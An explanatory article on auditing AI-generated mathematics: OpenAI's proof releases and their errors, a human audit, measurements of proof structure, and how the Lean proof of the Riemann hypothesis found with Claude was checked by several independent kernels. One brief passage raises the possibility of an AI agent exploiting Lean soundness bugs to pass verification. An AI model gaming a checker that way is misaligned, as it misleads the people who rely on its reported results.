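Also on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some without formal proofs might contain errors. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 28 years to read them all.

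The first errors came to light almost immediately. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure includes only problems already found.

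Neither Mint nor Infobae reports whether any of the 17 had a Lean proof, and how much the errors matter depends on that. Without a Lean proof, the written argument was the only support for the theorem, so a fatal sign error leaves the result unproved. If a manuscript had a Lean proof of the same statement, the theorem would still be proved and only the written argument would need repair. If the theorem as written were false despite a valid Lean proof, the formal statement could not have matched the written one.

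The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total. For those, an auditor must read the argument or find someone who can.

### A human audit of ten proofs

OpenAI's previous collection was small enough for people to read. It was published on 1 August 2026 and has ten chapters on subjects from coding theory to quantum information. OpenAI also supplied Lean proofs of the main results in all ten chapters, and according to OpenAI's records, these proofs contain no `sorry`. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assesses what human reviewers had established about the collection by 27 August.

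They worked from 18 reports, each on a single chapter, with at least one report for every chapter. They did not try to reconstruct all ten proofs again. They asked how much each reviewer had checked and sorted the reviewers' findings into four kinds:

- A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for someone else to verify it.
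- An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
- "Verification incomplete" means that nobody checked a step deeply enough to judge it either way.

No confirmed error remained in a main result, as expected if the Lean proofs are valid and their statements are faithful. The reviewers' comments on the written arguments are therefore more informative.

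Chapter 8 proves an inequality about volumes that Eugène Ehrhart conjectured. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified. Its theorem has an accepted Lean proof, but a specialist could not confirm the written argument for it.

In Chapter 6, an early review reported what looked like a serious mistake. A condition in the manuscript concerned the average probability of failure, written with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern success instead. The reviewers withdrew the objection because it applied only to the altered formula. A reader who finds an error in a paper whose main theorem has a Lean proof should compare the step with the original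 document and then with the Lean code. The error may be in the paper but not in the Lean proof, or the reader may have made it.

Some of the best support came from later research. Chapter 7 shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can come within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best answer to the closest vector problem in n dimensions. This problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. A later paper by Z. Song raises the factor to almost n^(1/8). If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies the earlier one, even if the earlier proof has faults.

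The audit has limits. The Sienickis organised the review project, wrote some of the material they assess, including the Chapter 6 review, and used AI to help prepare the article. Three of the ten chapters had only one report, and the Sienickis point out that the 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. Their conclusion is useful mainly for identifying what remains unchecked.

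### Who deserves the credit?

A proof term lists lemmas but not who thought of them, so questions about credit also require reading. Chapter 5 of the same collection gives lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. Three reports support the mathematics but note that the general methods were already well known and that the new contribution is the constructions that make them effective for the permanent. An auditor with only the Lean file could confirm the bounds and still give OpenAI too much credit for the methods.

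The Navier–Stokes dispute is more serious. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied it. Comparing the arguments could provide some evidence, and an investigator would have to examine both the paper and the Lean proof because they differ. Similar ideas alone would not settle the matter, because people approaching the same answer often use the same ideas. Mathematicians told NPR that people in the field could already sense they were close to a solution (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

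### Correct proofs that teach very little

The sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 = 10,000 can be verified by adding the hundred numbers. Dividing a square of dots into L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and so on also establishes the sum. Unlike the addition, it explains the result and shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n.

Mathematicians have made this kind of complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. Most of those NPR interviewed believed the proof was correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans." He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for studying fluids, including turbulence, but knowing only that a solution can break down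 does not provide those tools.

### Measuring how machines build proofs

Lemmas are one reason people can learn from a proof and reuse parts of it. Aryal, who counted the unused claims in AI-written proofs, also measured how much intermediate claims shorten such proofs. He randomly sampled 96 OpenAI projects, containing about 36,000 theorems, from a library of 524 projects and 26 million lines. He compared the sample's proof terms with those of Mathlib and two human research projects.

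His method relies on a theorem that Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s. Proof theorists call an intermediate claim a "cut", and Gentzen showed that it is always possible to eliminate cuts from a proof in standard logic. A small Lean theorem, adapted from one of Aryal's, has a single cut:

```lean
theorem chain (x y z : Nat) (first : x ≤ y) (second : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have middle : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans first second
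  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le middle
```

The intermediate claim is `middle`. To eliminate it, put its proof where the name appears, which leaves `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans first second)`. The new version is slightly shorter because the proof uses `middle` only once. If a claim's proof has size s and the main proof uses the claim u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when

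> (u − 1) × s > u + 1

Stating a claim of size 10 as a lemma saves 16 steps if the proof uses it three times, but adds two steps if the proof uses it only once. The logician George Boolos described an extreme case, an inference whose proof fits on a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

Aryal also looked for repeated pieces that the author had not turned into claims. He calculated how much shorter each proof would become if it proved every such piece once and reused it, and how much of that saving the author's own claims could achieve. These are his main results:

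| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the available saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share, for proofs that call no automated tactics | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The AI-written proofs therefore state many claims that save no space and omit many that would save some. However, by Aryal's averages, naming every worthwhile repeated piece would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 8 per cent and Mathlib's by about 3 per cent.

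A shorter proof isn't always easier to follow, either. An intermediate claim that appears only once lengthens the proof, but it may help a reader see where the argument is going. About three-quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib appear only once. Aryal's method also counts only identical repetitions, so it misses general lemmas that authors apply to different cases, which are often the most useful part of a proof. His results fit the complaint that machine-written proofs are hard to learn from, but they don't measure how well readers understand a proof.

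He also compared the kinds of steps that proofs use, ignoring names and subject matter as far as possible. The mix of steps in OpenAI's projects was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as that of random Mathlib samples. Much of that difference came from automated tactics, which write long stretches of proof. When he counted each call to such a tactic as one step, the ratio fell from 5.8 to 3.7 for OpenAI's projects and from 1.8 to 1.1 for the human research projects. He did not control this comparison for subject matter, and the human research projects come from only two efforts.

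Claude Code wrote all of the software for the study under Aryal's direction, so the measurements could have contained errors. To guard against this, Aryal tested the software against a mathematical rule that every proof must obey. At first the rule appeared to fail for more than half of the Mathlib proofs to which it applied, and he traced these failures to mistakes in the software. After several corrections, the rule held in every case. Aryal suggests that auditors could use similar measurements to pick out unusual proofs for closer reading, but he did not test whether unusual proofs are more likely to be faulty.

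### Proof as a social process

Pollack was answering the best-known argument that people must read proofs, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They published it in 1979, when many computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct. They described a proof as a message to other mathematicians, who simplify it, look for weak points and use it in their own work. Most published theorems receive little of this attention and never earn much confidence.

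De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to a theorem they have worked with for years. Such proofs are long and tedious, so nobody would want to read one, discuss it or adapt it to another problem. People would have only a machine's verdict, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to trust it in the same way.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read most formal proofs. But they assumed that a proof can gain trust only if people examine that particular proof, and Pollack already answered this with his point about independent checking. A checker also handles thousands of proofs, so every test of the checker helps people judge all of them. Likewise, examining a definition in a widely used library helps people judge every proof that relies on it. Mathematicians still argue about checkers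 and definitions, find faults in them and correct them in public, much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, but they spend less of that effort on individual derivations.

The older process has also become harder to rely on. It needs willing and careful readers, and no field has enough of them to read 722 manuscripts in a day. Auditors of the Riemann hypothesis proof had to judge a result that people had not yet read. If the statement is faithful and the proof has been checked, it would be unreasonable to withhold belief in the theorem until somebody has time to read the proof.

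De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have a stronger case about what mathematicians do with a proof after they believe it. Chapter 3 of OpenAI's August collection constructs a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Within weeks, Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to find a different source of examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and built new examples. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as independent reuse of the argument, although neither paper checks the original line by line. Fournier-Facio, Kun and Thom needed to know how the construction worked, and they could not have learned that just from seeing that Lean had accepted it.

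## How was the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis audited?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no accompanying paper.

Auditors had good reasons to be careful. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement (Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026), so the company stood to gain from the news. Alpöge himself wrote in a four-page note that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic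 mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted on his Xena Project blog four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean", so nobody could have chosen them to suit this one. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises them: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that the answers were satisfactory and that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reprints the joint statement in full.

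Most of the technical detail comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who kept a public log of his own checks. *RH Lean proof* (Sutherland, 2026) gives times, versions and output files, so readers can see what each check covered.

### Is the statement correct?

A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is its real part. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

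> ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function in a standard way to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that every other zero has real part ½.

The zeros determine how accurately a formula can predict the number of primes. For the first trillion whole numbers, the usual formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker. The hypothesis limits how large this error can be, however high we count.

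Here is Mathlib's definition, rewritten slightly and with comments added:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- zeta is zero at this point
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →    -- leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on
    s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- `re` means the real part
```

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

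Two of Lean's conventions could have changed what the statement means. Lean rounds `1 / 2` down to 0 when dividing natural numbers, but here it treats `1 / 2` as a real number because `s.re` is real. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean's version has to return some value there. The condition `s ≠ 1` keeps that arbitrary value from affecting the statement.

The rest of the meaning is in the definition of `riemannZeta`, which an auditor has to trace further. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the theory of this function and related L-functions to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... The usual proof depends on the behaviour of L-functions, so completing it is a fair test of the definitions.

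In 2025, Loeffler and Stoll wrote that they had not attempted to prove their formalisation of the hypothesis equivalent to the earlier one by Gomes and Kontorovich, and that test was still missing. The joint statement relies instead on careful vetting of Mathlib's definition by experts in Lean and number theory. Careful reading is strong evidence here because the definition is short and concerns a function that appears in every textbook on the subject.

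### Does the library compile?

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a complete Lean project records the versions it needs so that other people can compile the same code. According to the joint statement, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library within a day and reproduced the same exported proof.

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files with version 4.33.1 of both Lean and Mathlib. The build finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, with no errors. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official cache, and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out an altered copy of Mathlib, provided the official cache is sound.

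Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which employs the proof's author. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else had repeated the work, but other people obtained the same export, and Sutherland published his commands and the fingerprints of his files so that anyone can look for a discrepancy.

### Does it prove exactly that statement?

The community wrote a challenge file that isolates the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Lean's official comparison tool, comparator, and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche both found that its statement matched that of the theorem in Alpöge's library. Mathlib's definition dates from 2025 at the latest, so Claude's proof could not have influenced it.

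Sutherland's challenge file contains five statements, and con-leche confirmed all of them. They include the Riemann hypothesis and a version of it for a wider family of functions, discussed below.

He also tested the meaning of the theorem from another direction. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements that are equivalent to the hypothesis. Mathematicians know many of these. Whether or not it was among the ones Sutherland used, an inequality due to Jeffrey Lagarias shows the value of such a test:

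> σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × log Hₙ, for every n ≥ 1

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, while the right-hand side is about 28.3. Lagarias proved that the inequality holds for every n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

A Lean proof of this inequality would help an auditor who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The inequality involves only divisors, fractions, logarithms and the exponential function, whose definitions are much easier to read. Lagarias's published theorem shows that the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, so the auditor wouldn't need to rely on Mathlib's definition.

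### Is the proof valid?

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Sutherland also searched everything the library loads and found 15 axioms, all declared in Lean's core. Those 15 include `sorryAx`, which is available in every Lean file, so a separate list of the axioms each theorem depends on was still necessary.

The search also found no native-evaluation axioms in Alpöge's files, and the theorems' axiom lists don't include the older general ones. So the fault that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's last theorem does not affect this proof, even though the fault was still present in Lean 4.33.1.

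Several programs then checked the derivation. These are the results that Sutherland had recorded by 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:17 | leanchecker, which sends every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections |
| 19:05 | nanoda, on the full exported proof | Accepted after 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche, on the full exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
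| About 21:55 | lean4lean, on every compiled file | Accepted, but five files needed a second run |

The five files contain large calculations that the author left to the kernel. lean4lean stopped at its default step limit, then accepted the files after Sutherland raised the limit. Reaching the limit doesn't show whether a proof is correct. Sutherland published the settings for the second run. Without them, "all files passed" would have been misleading.

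The version of Lean matters more, because Alpöge's library uses 4.33.1 and the three soundness bugs that Daniel Selsam found were fixed in 4.34.0. leanchecker presumably ran with the same version as the library, so its kernel may have lacked those fixes. In September, nanoda also had one of the three bugs. The best evidence therefore comes from con-leche, which has its own proof of correctness.

con-leche was very new, though. Its author, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he had "just created" it when the community needed it. He had begun in July with a different design, in which a checker would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went along. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. A tool that he built along the way, for rewriting complicated data types in terms of a few simple ones, turned out to be useful on its own.

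The copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 could not check Alpöge's proof because they don't support one of its data types. Sutherland had to use a development version of con-leche. The joint statement also lists con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. If that is right, somebody must have run a newer version of con-ron by the following day.

The proof might still exploit an unknown bug. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone had asked it to. That is mildly reassuring, though a proof could also exploit a bug by accident. It is more reassuring that the same library passed nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, which are separate programs. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", and on this evidence he seems to be right.

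### What had finished when?

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel first among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Sutherland's log doesn't support this. On the evening of 20 November, he was still running the official kernel on the export in its default and "paranoid" settings, and neither run had produced a result. A complete run of comparator was also unfinished, although it had already passed the comparison of statements and the axiom check.

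The communities published their statement at 13:55 on 21 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Some full replays were still running more than a day later, in the version of the log from 16:10 UTC on 22 November. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* identifies them as the official kernel's check of the full export and the end-to-end run.

There are two likely explanations. The joint statement may refer loosely to leanchecker, which uses the official kernel and had processed every file on the first evening, although it reads Lean's compiled files, not the export. Or someone else may have finished a run on the export before Sutherland did, since dozens of people had the same file. The statement doesn't say who ran which program.

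The delay itself is not suspicious. Lean's kernel uses one thread, while nanoda used 80 threads for almost 28 minutes, which could amount to 37 hours of processor time. A kernel doing a similar amount of work on one thread would need more than a day.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the full export before the statement came out. But as of the morning of 21 November, an auditor could cite Sutherland's log only as evidence that Lean's kernel had rechecked every compiled file, not that it had rechecked the export.

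### Repeating the checks

An auditor can repeat the checks without compiling 17 million lines, because Sutherland published the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory to process it. con-leche needs about 50 and takes less than four minutes on 64 threads, so a rented server is enough.

The downloaded proof doesn't have to come from a trusted source. If it contains a valid derivation of the right statement, the Riemann hypothesis is true whoever produced it. The challenge file does need a trusted source, because a wrong definition there could make an easier theorem look like the hypothesis. That file imports only Mathlib and is far smaller, so a cautious auditor can build it from source and download only the proof.

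Checking the export also runs none of the code in Alpöge's 175,187 files.

### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge writes in his note that the method settles the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as well as the classical one, and that he expects the Extended Riemann Hypothesis to follow "with more time" (Freedom Bunker). Mathematicians use these names in different ways. Sutherland specifies that in his log the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

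A Dirichlet L-function is a sum like zeta's, but with coefficients that repeat in a pattern. With the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, it is

> 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Alpöge's theorem covers every pattern of this kind, called a Dirichlet character. Number theorists also study many other L-functions, such as those from elliptic curves, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't extend to all of them.

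The generalised statement is also harder to write correctly. The pattern 1, 0 gives the sum 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, for instance at about 9.06i, whose real part is 0. So replacing zeta in Mathlib's definition with any Dirichlet L-function would produce a false statement. The formal version has to exclude such zeros, but excluding too many would make the theorem weaker than the conjecture.

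The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. For the other theorems, the public evidence is that they match Sutherland's challenge file and that the checkers accept their proofs. Anyone who wants to rely on the generalised hypothesis, which many published results in number theory assume, should therefore read its statement in that file.

### What people understand so far

The audit established the theorem without anyone reading the argument. Alpöge's note outlines the argument. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge replaced that technique with transformations applied one after another, and he credits Claude with determining how many the argument needs. Lean didn't check this outline, so the audit doesn't confirm that it describes the proof in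 the files.

Alex Kontorovich, one of the two people who had formalised the hypothesis earlier, told the Associated Press that a paper should give readers a deep understanding of why its result is true. Asked whether he understood this proof, he said, "Not yet", and added, "But I have to do the work" (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*). James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

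By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had published a draft to help his colleagues follow the proof's methods, according to unwire.hk. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

Alpöge's note mentioned a machine-generated written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. He later apologised for what IBTimes Australia calls a joke about the number, so it should not be cited as a measurement. The apology does not affect the Lean files, which other people have counted and compiled. The same IBTimes Australia report, from 2 December, mentions a rival claim to have proved the hypothesis but no error in Alpöge's proof.

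### The Clay Institute and the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. On 22 November, a day after the joint statement, its website still listed the problem as "Unsolved", as unwire.hk noted. The listing was not a verdict on the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

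Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said the road to real understanding would be "long and difficult". He later told the BBC that discussions about the prize were continuing and the institute had not reached a decision (TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*). He said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

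The institute therefore has to decide whether a proof found largely by Claude is eligible, and what counts as publishing it. An archive of Lean files is not a journal article, so the two-year period may not have started. Even if the institute accepted the release as publication, it could not consider an award before November 2028 under the present rules.
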